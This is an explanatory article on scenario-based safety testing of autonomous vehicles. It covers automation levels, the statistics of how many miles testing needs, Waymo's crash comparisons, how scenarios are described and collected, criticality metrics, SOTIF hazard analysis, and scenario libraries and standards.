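# Safety-critical driving scenarios as tests for autonomous vehicles

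## Why autonomous vehicles are tested on scenarios as well as miles

Scenario-based testing checks the safety of an autonomous vehicle by putting it in specific traffic situations that could end in a crash. For example, a car might cut in close ahead, a child might step out from behind a parked van, or a truck might change lanes and reveal a stationary car. Engineers collect such situations, describe them precisely enough to repeat them, run the vehicle through them in simulation, on a test track or on a road, and judge how it behaved. They also use the older method of driving long distances in ordinary traffic and counting what goes wrong. They need both methods, mainly because serious crashes are very rare per mile.

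*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that begins with an initial scene and spans a certain amount of time. It includes the road, the road users and what they do. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. A scenario is safety-critical if a collision happens in it, or if a collision is likely unless someone acts quickly or has acted cautiously beforehand.

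### Who is driving

The tests concern the automated driving system (ADS). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The term applies only to Levels 3, 4 and 5 on a scale that starts at 0, where a human does everything.

At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, even without warning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist on a freeway, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as heavy freeway traffic, while a person stays available to take over on request. A Level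 4 system must cope without human help when something breaks or conditions change, and bring the vehicle to a safe state. A robotaxi that works within one mapped part of a city is a Level 4 service. The levels describe the feature in use, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next.

If a Level 2 system overlooks a car cutting in, the driver is supposed to brake. A driverless Level 4 car has nobody to do this, so the developer has to show beforehand that the system can cope alone.

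An autonomous vehicle only has to handle situations within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, describes the automation level and the ODD together as a promise to the public about what a feature can do. The ODD also determines which scenarios belong in the test programme. Black ice, for example, matters a great deal for a robotaxi in Oslo but hardly at all for one in Phoenix.

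### The mileage problem

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a rate of F per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. As n grows, that chance shrinks. Once it has fallen to 5%, a fleet that still has no deaths has passed a test that a fleet with rate F would fail 95 times in 100, and a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than F. The distance needed is

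n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

Kalra and Paddock put the American death rate into this formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Harder questions cost far more, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

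| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

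The number of miles needed also grows as the fleet's true rate approaches the human rate, since smaller differences are harder to detect. Showing a death rate 5% lower than that of human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

The death rate for human drivers has changed little since then. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. A lower human rate makes the test longer, so at 0.99 autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 303 million miles without a death.

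Safety engineers have criticised the calculation. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND report omits its predecessors in aerospace, who had worked on the problem nearly 25 years earlier, and quoted the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who considers the report dated. Another contributor objected, probably more importantly, that the formula assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. Companies take many precautions when they build a car, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence their engineers already had. This objection is fair, though it only weakens the calculation. The engineers' earlier confidence needs evidence of its own, and scenario tests are one of the main ways to get it. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*,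 proposed scenario tests for this reason, after rejecting validation by distance as uneconomic for the higher levels of automation.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

In 2016 the largest driverless programme, Google's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

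Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they depend on how Waymo made the comparison. Its analysts used police crash records from the same counties, excluded freeways, and weighted the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where the robotaxis drive most. They also raised the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the 82% would fall to the mid-seventies, which is still a large effect.

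In an independent study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. By that measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with an injury or death, according to *Rise of the machines*, their preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The injury comparison is biased in Waymo's favour because about half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by a similar amount.

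There is strong evidence that this fleet has been safer than average human driving on these streets, but the evidence on other questions, including deaths, is much weaker. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant one. (The figure of 275 million miles is for a comparison with the national rate and assumes a fleet with no deaths.) The average also combines very different results. Injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes are down only 48%, and these include the many cases in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a lower crash rate than the human average does not make a deployment "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

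The figure also cannot establish that a new software version is safe, because it pools every release Waymo has put on the road. Splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet now adds roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, driving 275 million miles on one unchanged version would take about 16 months, so a company that updated its software once a year would never reach that total on any version.

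Detecting a change in injury rates can take less time than people sometimes assume. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about three. If a bad software release raised the whole fleet's injury rate to the human level, Waymo could probably tell from the crash counts within weeks. But the public would be exposed to the release during those weeks, and a company with fifty cars would need far longer to detect the problem.

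A new city has the same problem, because it starts with almost no miles. Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis only in June 2026, and the city still accounts for just 8.6 million of the total miles. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Waymo's own later count, over 21 million Austin miles, shows 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Neither figure was available when the service opened there, and the study by Teoh and colleagues came out 18 months after the last crash it covered. Success elsewhere is some evidence, but cities differ. Waymo's human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to new locations or to other companies.

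Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to approve a release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo uses crash rates from the road only afterwards, to check that decision.

### One cut-in at three levels

Most of the evidence needed before an autonomous vehicle is released must come from situations set up deliberately, so testers need a way to describe them. Menzel and colleagues proposed describing each scenario at three levels, because no single description suits everyone who uses it. The functional level describes the scenario in words, which experts can discuss when they analyse hazards. The logical level gives ranges of physical quantities, which engineers need for writing requirements. The concrete level gives one exact value for each quantity, so that a simulated test can be repeated.

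The functional scenario for a car cutting in is a sentence such as "On a motorway, a car from the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane close ahead." The sentence can include more detail. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example with another car in the lane to the left, so the ego vehicle cannot swerve left to avoid the car cutting in.

The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range for each. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) has about the simplest version possible, with two numbers that describe the moment of the lane change:

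- the gap between the cars, from just above 0 to 90 metres;
- the rate at which the gap changes, from −20 metres per second (closing fast) to +10 (opening).

The ranges of values in a logical scenario come from recorded human driving. The scenario can also specify which values tend to occur together and, as *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes, how likely each value is.

A concrete scenario has one value from each range. The table shows three concrete scenarios, all with the ego vehicle closing on the other car at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The other car is assumed to hold its speed, and the ego vehicle to brake at a constant rate, just hard enough to avoid contact. Time to collision is the time until the cars would collide if neither changed speed or course.

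| Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed, starting at once | Braking needed, starting after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 7.5 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 3.1 s | 1.3 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.3 s | 3.2 m/s² | 16 m/s² |

On a dry road a car can brake at about 8 to 10 m/s². The first cut-in is ordinary traffic, and the second calls for gentle braking. In the third, a system that reacts at once stops closing the gap in time, while one that takes a full second to react cannot avoid the crash. The claim that "the vehicle handles cut-ins" could refer to any of the three, so it means little without numbers.

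The logical level also connects scenarios to miles. A tester can multiply how often each cut-in occurs on real roads (its exposure) by the chance that the vehicle crashes in it, then add up the products to get the vehicle's overall crash rate in cut-ins. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing* uses this sum. In principle, it lets a tester estimate the rate of a rare event without waiting for it on the road, provided that the exposure figures are right and the parameters capture what matters. Two parameters leave out some of what matters, such as a wet road or a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

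Each added parameter, however, multiplies the number of scenarios to test. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "dimensionality explosion" in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*. Thirty values for each of the two numbers above make 900 concrete scenarios. A third parameter, such as the duration of the lane change, also with thirty values, would make 27,000, and a fourth 810,000. Even then, the tested gaps would be about 3 metres apart. For the untested values in between, testers usually assume that a small change in a parameter produces a small change in the outcome. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, doubt that this holds for vehicles that perceive the road through machine learning, because a slight change in the input can make such software misclassify it.

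### From finding a scenario to judging the result

Neurohr and colleagues divide the process into six steps. Engineers first find scenarios, through expert analysis or in recorded traffic and crashes, and describe them, often at the logical level. They then state what the vehicle must do in them. Next they derive test cases, each of which combines a scenario with criteria for pass and fail. The cut-in rules of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, are an official example of such criteria. Engineers run the tests in simulation, with physical vehicles or with a mixture of the two, and evaluate each run against the criteria. Finally, they use the results in the safety case. Traffic keeps changing after that, with new kinds of vehicle, new rules and human drivers who adapt to robotaxis. Neurohr and colleagues therefore want developers to monitor their vehicles for as long as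 they are in service and to keep updating the scenarios. Failures on public roads are an obvious source of new ones.

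## Finding dangerous situations in crash records, driving logs and hazard analysis

Engineers look for test scenarios in crash records and driving logs. They also use hazard analysis to predict which situations a particular vehicle might not handle safely. Crash records show which situations hurt people but include little detail about the seconds before impact. Driving logs record those seconds in full but contain very few crashes. Hazard analysis needs no data, so it can identify situations that have never happened, but only those that someone thinks of.

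### Crash records

*Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), a report for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sorts about 5.9 million crashes into 37 types. That total, estimated from a national sample of police reports, covers all crashes that police recorded in 2004 involving at least one car, van, SUV or pickup truck. Each type describes how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent, for example "lead vehicle stopped" or "running red light". The last type, "other", accounts for only 0.6% of the crashes.

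Najm and colleagues combined two older lists of crash types. General Motors had 44 types, each described as a short narrative. In one, a driver reaches for something on the floor and does not notice that the car ahead has stopped. The national database had no code for some of these details, and repeating the counts with newer data took a lot of work. The Department of Transportation's list of 65 types relied on database codes but left out crashes with more than two vehicles. Najm and colleagues defined every type in the combined list by codes, so that analysts could repeat the count each year.

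A crash can fit more than one type. If a driver takes an icy road too fast, skids and hits a car that has stopped ahead, the crash is both a loss of control and a crash with a stopped lead vehicle. Najm and colleagues put the types in a fixed order and removed the crashes that matched each type before moving on to the next. Loss of control and running a red light come near the top of the order, so the skid counts only as a loss of control. They reasoned that a system that prevents skids would help no matter what the car then hit. The method also stops developers from counting the same crashes twice. If two safety systems each prevent the same 10% of crashes, together they still prevent only 10%.

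As a result, the "lead vehicle stopped" type no longer includes most of the skids, so braking tests based on it alone would include too few slippery roads.

Najm and colleagues ranked the types by number of crashes, by economic cost and by "functional years lost", which is the years of life lost through death plus the years of capacity lost through injury. A death counts as 42.7 years and a minor injury as 0.07. The ranking depends a good deal on the measure, as five of the types show. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

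| Pre-crash type | Crashes in 2004 | Functional years lost | Years lost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 240,000 | 0.25 |
| Loss of control while simply driving along | 529,000 | 478,000 | 0.90 |
| Changing lanes, both vehicles going the same way | 338,000 | 71,000 | 0.21 |
| Drifting into oncoming traffic | 124,000 | 206,000 | 1.7 |
| Pedestrian hit by a vehicle that was not turning or changing lanes | 39,000 | 144,000 | 3.7 |

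The pedestrian crashes in the last row rank 27th by number but sixth by years lost. One such crash results in about 15 times as many lost years as a collision with a stopped car. A company that filled its scenario library in proportion to crash counts would test rear-end collisions thoroughly and pedestrian crashes hardly at all. The figures for years lost are rough estimates, because police officers judge injuries at the roadside and the conversion to medical severity relied on data from 1982 to 1986. Errors from these sources could move a crash type a few places in the ranking, but they could hardly explain a factor of 15.

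The police records often lack details of what happened just before the crash. Across all the drivers, information is missing on blocked views for 26%, distraction for 42%, and attempts to brake or steer away for 65%. Police noted a blocked view for 3% of drivers, but with 26% unknown, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 29%, even if every completed entry is right. The records therefore give little idea of how often people step out from behind parked vans. They also omit crashes that nobody reported to the police.

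The types also match the situations in this report unevenly. Cut-ins fall under lane changes, together with overtaking and merging. Cut-outs have no separate type. General Motors had described a cut-out in which the middle of three cars pulls out at the last moment and the rear car hits the front one, but Najm and colleagues put it under a type for drivers who change lanes themselves and then run into someone. Occlusion has no type either, and appears in the data only if police noted it. None of the variables behind the typology gives the gap between two vehicles or their closing speed, so the typology provides weighted functional scenarios, but the parameter ranges have to come from another source.

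As a check, Najm and colleagues read 236 police reports from Massachusetts and tried to assign each crash to one of the types. The only one that didn't fit was a crash in which a towed car sideswiped six parked cars. This suggests that the types have good coverage, though nearly any crash would fit types this broad.

A more serious limitation for autonomous vehicles is that the records show how human drivers fail. Leaving the road while simply driving along ranks second in years lost. Police recorded alcohol for 28% of the drivers in those crashes and sleepiness for 12%. Neither affects an ADS, so this type probably deserves less of its test programme than the ranking suggests. An ADS also has weaknesses of its own, which records of human crashes cannot reveal. Researchers still use the 37 types for comparison. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal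 Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, relates two newer catalogues to them when it reports how many situations its software can produce.

### Searching driving logs

Test fleets record far more driving than anyone could watch, and nearly all of it is uneventful, so software has to find the interesting moments. *SMc2f* (2026), which describes a tool for searching these logs, lists motorway cruising and waiting at traffic lights as typical contents.

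1. **Clean the tracks.** A log gives the position of every nearby road user many times a second. The software behind *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which works with 50 readings a second, removes missing data, smooths the signals and corrects for the curve of the road. Without that correction, a car that keeps to its lane round a bend would appear to move sideways.
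2. **Choose the stretches of driving.** *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) starts from Waymo's public collection of 104,000 clips, each 9.1 seconds long with ten readings a second. From the part meant for training software, it keeps clips from highways and main roads in which the Waymo car holds at least 5 metres per second for five seconds. That leaves 25,906.
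3. **Change the viewpoint.** The software converts every position into a distance ahead of the ego vehicle and an offset to the side.
4. **Apply the rule.** A cut-in is a vehicle that starts outside the ego vehicle's lane, ends up inside it, and is close ahead when it gets there. The rule needs numbers. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, part of the definition is that the other car's sideways offset, measured from the ego vehicle's lane, stays below half a metre for 0.8 seconds. The waiting time excludes a car that only touches the lane and goes back.
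5. **Measure the moment of entry.** The software stores the gap and the rate at which it is changing, which are the two parameters of the simplest logical cut-in scenario.

Each threshold is a choice that excludes some driving data. The minimum speed in the second step, for instance, removes slow city traffic, where cars constantly squeeze in front of one another.

Rules about position also miss dangers that depend on what an object is or signals. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) gives the example of a bus at the kerb, which has the same track whether or not it is a school bus with its stop arm out. The paper's software turns each video frame into a graph of road users and the relations between them, then searches for sequences of graphs that match a description. The researchers tried it on 850 logs of 15 seconds each and some dashcam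 footage. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's engineers searched logs covering millions of miles using both rules and AI models that interpret images and text. They sorted what they found into 11 categories, such as cut-ins, cyclists, construction zones and debris on the road, and also chose some scenes by hand.

### Measuring how close it came

Most cut-ins are harmless, so analysts use criticality metrics to pick out the near misses. These are formulas that calculate a measure of danger from positions and speeds. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021) reviewed dozens of them in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, and three are especially common.

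**Time to collision (TTC)**, as before, assumes that both road users keep their present speed and course. For an ego vehicle at speed v₁ that is a distance d behind a slower vehicle at speed v₂,

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂).

If the ego vehicle is not closing in, TTC is infinite.

**Required deceleration** is the gentlest constant braking that avoids the collision. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed,

a = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d).

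**Post-encroachment time (PET)** applies when two paths cross. It is the time between the moment the first road user leaves the shared patch of road and the moment the second one enters it:

PET = t(second enters) − t(first leaves).

Post-encroachment time (PET) describes what happened, so analysts can calculate it only after the encounter. Time to collision (TTC) and required deceleration are predictions that can change with each new measurement.

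The table applies all three to a cut-in and to two other encounters.

| Encounter | TTC | Required deceleration | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car doing 19 m/s cuts in 24 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which is doing 25 m/s | 4 s | 0.75 m/s² | none, as the paths do not cross |
| The ego vehicle follows 9 m behind another car, both doing 30 m/s | infinite | 0 | none, as the paths do not cross |
| A pedestrian leaves the ego vehicle's path after 2.0 s; the ego vehicle, 30 m away at a steady 12 m/s, gets there after 2.5 s | infinite | 0 | 0.5 s |

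The second encounter is perfectly safe as measured by TTC. But the cars would collide if the one in front braked at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle braked just as hard one second later. During that second, the gap would shrink from 9 metres to 6, and the ego vehicle would end up 6 m/s faster than the car ahead. That speed difference would remain while both cars braked, so they would collide one second later. TTC would be infinite until two seconds before the crash. Time headway is a simple measure that does detect this danger. It is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the car ahead is now, which here is 0.3 seconds. According to Westhofen and colleagues, several countries use time headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines.

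In the third encounter, the pedestrian avoids being hit by half a second. TTC does not detect the danger because its formula predicts no contact. Westhofen and colleagues point out that this is common at intersections, where two paths may cross but a simple prediction rarely puts both road users in the same place at the same time. They advise against relying on TTC alone there.

A hidden pedestrian is even harder to find in a driving log. While a child is hidden behind a van, the ego vehicle's log contains no child, so there is no TTC to calculate. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 12 m/s, the first TTC in the log is 0.8 seconds and the required deceleration is already 7.2 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. If the child stays behind the van, the log shows an uneventful drive past a parked vehicle, and some of the closest calls are probably recorded this way.

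Required deceleration has an advantage over TTC because it accounts for speed. Combining the two formulas gives a = (v₁ − v₂) / (2 × TTC). At a TTC of 2 seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s needs 5 m/s². An analyst who flags everything with a TTC under 2 seconds therefore treats a car rolling up to a queue the same as a near miss on a motorway.

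An analyst must also choose the threshold for flagging a clip, and because danger is rare, even an accurate filter will flag mostly harmless clips. Suppose a log holds a million clips, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It will flag 95 dangerous clips and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged clips is dangerous. Westhofen and colleagues accept this in a first pass, where missing a dangerous clip matters more than collecting too many harmless ones, and other metrics can then narrow the results. The "worst time to collision" suits a first pass because it covers every movement the two vehicles could make, including sudden braking by the car ahead. It would flag the close follower in the table, along with many uneventful drives.

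Estimating a filter's sensitivity requires knowing which clips were dangerous, and people can disagree about that. The right threshold may also depend on who is driving, since a computer might be able to react in a gap that is too short for a human driver.

Even a good filter can find only events that happened. *ScenarioCharacterization* (2026) describes software that also makes small changes to the recorded movements and scores the result again. This may show that an ordinary-looking drive would have ended in a crash if one driver had braked late. This method is close to inventing scenarios, which a later section covers.

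Driving logs are a biased sample because fleets drive where their operators send them, and careful vehicles with careful supervisors rarely crash. *RCG* (2025) notes that large public collections such as Waymo's therefore lack examples of what people do in the last moment before a collision, such as trying to soften an impact they can no longer avoid. The researchers instead used image-recognition software to reconstruct movements from a collection of accident videos, then checked the results by hand. The resulting dataset contains about 144 crashes and 385 trajectories, each labelled "aggressor", "recipient" or "bystander". It is valuable because neither police reports nor fleet logs provide this material, but the sample is very small and includes only crashes caught on camera.

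### Hazard analysis

The third approach starts from the vehicle. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022 on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers situations in which every part of the vehicle works as designed but the design is not good enough. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending images.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the standard calls a shortcoming of this kind a functional insufficiency. It is an insufficiency of specification if the engineers left something out of the requirements, or a performance insufficiency if the technology has reached its limits. Either may do no harm for years, until the vehicle meets a circumstance that exposes it, which the standard calls a triggering condition.

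*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) gives a simple example of a performance insufficiency, in which the ego vehicle's radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This makes no difference on a straight road, but on a bend the radar detects a slower car ahead late, and the ego vehicle may brake too late. The triggering condition is the combination of the bend and the slower car, since neither would cause the problem alone. Other typical triggers are bad weather, glare and unusual road users, according to *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

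*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which the ego vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The operational design domain consists of straight city streets with one lane in each direction and vehicles parked along the side.

They begin with the harm, an injury to the pedestrian, and ask what the ego vehicle would have to do to cause it. It would have to keep following its lane at a speed that leaves too little distance to brake. So far they have assumed nothing about the vehicle's sensors or software, so the same analysis would apply to any design.

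Next they look for a weakness that would explain this behaviour. The vehicle cannot correctly predict what a pedestrian will do if that pedestrian is out of sight. This weakness comes from a gap in the specification, which doesn't state that the streets in the ODD contain hidden areas and that people may be in them. As a result, the vehicle treats the space behind a van as empty. The triggering condition is therefore the presence of a pedestrian in a hidden area.

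Based on this analysis, engineers can also add hidden areas to the vehicle's model of its surroundings and require the vehicle to respond to road users it cannot yet see. If the vehicle relies on machine learning, its training data must include labeled hidden areas. No sensor can see through a van, but Koopman and Widen stress that the standard still requires the vehicle as a whole to be safe, which in this case presumably means slowing down.

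On the same street, the detection software could also fail to recognise a pedestrian whose head and shoulders are visible above a car bonnet. This would be a performance problem rather than a gap in the specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes in the triggering condition for a missed detection both the missed object and whatever else made it hard to detect, such as rain or an unusual appearance. The tests would therefore have to vary how much of the pedestrian is visible, the clothing and the light. Tests for the specification gap would vary the ego vehicle's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. A crash report would describe both cases as "pedestrian, vehicle going straight".

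Engineers turn such findings into tests by writing a scenario around each triggering condition, choosing concrete values, and setting pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's response. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes this sequence, which begins with the operational design domain (ODD).

The difficult part is thinking of the triggering conditions. An annex to ISO 21448 illustrates one systematic method, systems-theoretic process analysis. A German case study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), applies it to an autonomous vehicle. Analysts draw the vehicle as a set of control loops. For each command, such as "brake", they ask what would happen if it came too late, too weakly or never, and then what in the surroundings could cause that. They can do this while the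 vehicle is still a concept.

A method like this makes omissions less likely, but Neurohr and colleagues argue that experts cannot work through all the combinations that real traffic produces, and that no method of this kind can guarantee a complete list. Analysts tend to identify dangers they have met before or can easily picture. The analysis also doesn't show how often a triggering condition occurs. Nolte and colleagues call their example hypothetical and leave out the risk assessment, so it shows how to reason about hidden pedestrians but not how much testing they deserve. Many triggering conditions are also specific to one design. A bend that causes one company's radar to fail may not affect another's, so one developer's list is of limited use to another.

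### Combining the sources

Neurohr and colleagues describe two ways of combining expert judgement with data. Experts can define the classes of scenario and take the probabilities from recorded traffic, or they can start from recorded events and sort them into classes. The example of the pedestrian between parked cars shows why several sources help. Police reports often don't record the hidden area, but hazard analysis identifies it as the thing to test. Crash records show that the scenario is worth testing, since the pedestrian had run into the road in 36% of the 39,000 crashes in which a vehicle that was not turning or changing lanes hit a pedestrian. Driving logs can supply the numbers for a logical scenario, such as how fast people walk out and how fast cars pass a row of parked vehicles. Accident videos show what drivers and pedestrians do once a collision is close.

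Comparing the sources can also reveal mistakes in them. If the crash records contain a type of situation that the hazard analysis never produced, the analysts missed it. If a search of the driving logs finds no example of a triggering condition, the condition may be very rare or the search rule may be wrong, and somebody should check which.

Developers who combine these sources need to be careful with frequencies. The collection in *WOD-E2E* contains only unusual scenes by design, so developers cannot use it to estimate how common cut-ins are. To estimate exposure, testers need complete logs, including uneventful driving, from roads that resemble the intended ODD. Neurohr and colleagues point out that someone has to argue for that resemblance, because the data are not enough to establish it. Searching data can also find only dangers that have left a trace in the recordings, and even combining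 all of these sources will miss a danger that no camera has recorded, no police officer has noted and no engineer has imagined.

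## Scenario catalogues and how regulators use them

Scenario libraries store the dangerous situations that engineers find in a form that other people can search and run again. Some entries are one-sentence descriptions, and others are files that a simulator can play directly. Around 2020, some people working on vehicle regulation hoped that a single international library would become the basis for approving autonomous vehicles. Regulators have mostly chosen instead to put at most a limited set of scenarios into law and make the manufacturer responsible for the rest.

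### Six layers

Many libraries divide a scenario into six layers. The German research project PEGASUS, which ended in 2019, used this scheme for motorways, and other researchers later extended it to city streets. The table applies the six layers to a scenario in which a child steps out from behind a parked van.

| Layer | What it contains | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Lanes, kerbs, markings, signs | A straight street with one lane each way |
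| 2. Roadside objects | Buildings, trees, barriers | House fronts and a hedge |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, diversions | None |
| 4. Moving road users | Vehicles, people and animals, and what they do | The ego vehicle at 40 km/h, the van, the child walking at 5 km/h |
| 5. Weather | Rain, light, state of the road surface | Low sun, wet road |
| 6. Digital information | Radio messages, map data, signal states | None |

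The parked van belongs to layer 4 because it could drive off, and the wet surface belongs to layer 5 because the weather causes it. A traffic light's pole is in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6 in the city version of the scheme.

The layers let an engineer change one thing at a time, for instance by running the same street in fog. They also make some gaps easy to find. If layer 3 is empty in every scenario, the library has no roadworks. Occlusion is harder to search for because it does not belong to any layer. Whether the van hides the child depends on their positions and on where the ego vehicle's sensors are mounted, so someone has to calculate when the child first becomes visible to each vehicle, or label the scenario by hand.

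### File formats and standards

ASAM, an association of car makers and software suppliers, publishes two widely used file formats. OpenDRIVE describes each road as a line made of straight stretches and curves, then adds the lanes on either side, their widths and markings, and the signs and junctions. OpenSCENARIO describes what happens on the road. A file in the older version starts with each road user's initial position and speed, followed by a series of events, each with a trigger and an action. In a cut-in, the trigger might be "the gap to the ego vehicle falls below 25 metres" and the action "move one lane to the left within three seconds".

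If the other car moved over at a fixed time, say ten seconds after the start, an ego vehicle that had been driving slowly would still be far behind and face no danger. Tying the trigger to the gap instead makes the cut-in happen at 25 metres, as long as the ego vehicle is catching up. The drawback is that the test doesn't reward an ego vehicle for having kept its distance earlier.

A newer version, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets users write constraints instead of exact values, such as "a car overtakes and then enters the lane 10 to 30 metres ahead". Software then picks values that satisfy the constraints. The older format is closest to a concrete scenario, and the newer one to a logical scenario. Neither includes a complete model of how cars and tyres behave, so two simulators can run the same file somewhat differently.

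A tester needs only the part of the library that fits the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). ASAM contrasts a slow shuttle on a fixed city route, which may meet pedestrians and cyclists, with a system for dry, divided motorways. To filter a library in this way, the scenarios and the ODD must use the same terms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a series of five standards that covers this and related tasks:

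- ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary.
- ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It grew largely out of Japanese work and covers dangers that come from poor perception, from other traffic and from the vehicle's own physical limits.
- ISO 34503, published by ISO (2023), classifies the elements of an ODD, such as zones and drivable areas, and relates them to scenarios.
- ISO 34504 sorts scenarios into categories by means of tags.
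- ISO 34505, from 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

To turn the 25-metre cut-in scenario into a test case, an engineer still has to add the purpose of the test, the place to run it (in simulation or on a track), the steps to follow and the expected result, such as "no contact". A large scenario library can therefore contain very few tests. The ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

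### Five libraries

The best-known libraries come from national research programmes, and their origins explain much of what is in them.

| Library | Origin | Main contents | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pool | University of Warwick, UK | Scenarios from many sources and for many kinds of road, in a common description language | Organisations that register |
| ADScene | French car makers and research institutes | Scenarios from recorded driving, crash data and expert analysis | Mainly partners and licensed users |
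| SAKURA | Research programme of the Japanese government | Scenarios and parameter ranges from measured Japanese traffic, at first on motorways | Mainly the programme's partners |
| StreetWise | TNO, a Dutch research organisation | Scenarios that software has extracted from recorded driving, with their frequencies | TNO's partners and customers |
| PEGASUS | German research project, 2016 to 2019 | Logical scenarios for a Level 3 system on motorways | Mainly the project's partners, though the methods are public |

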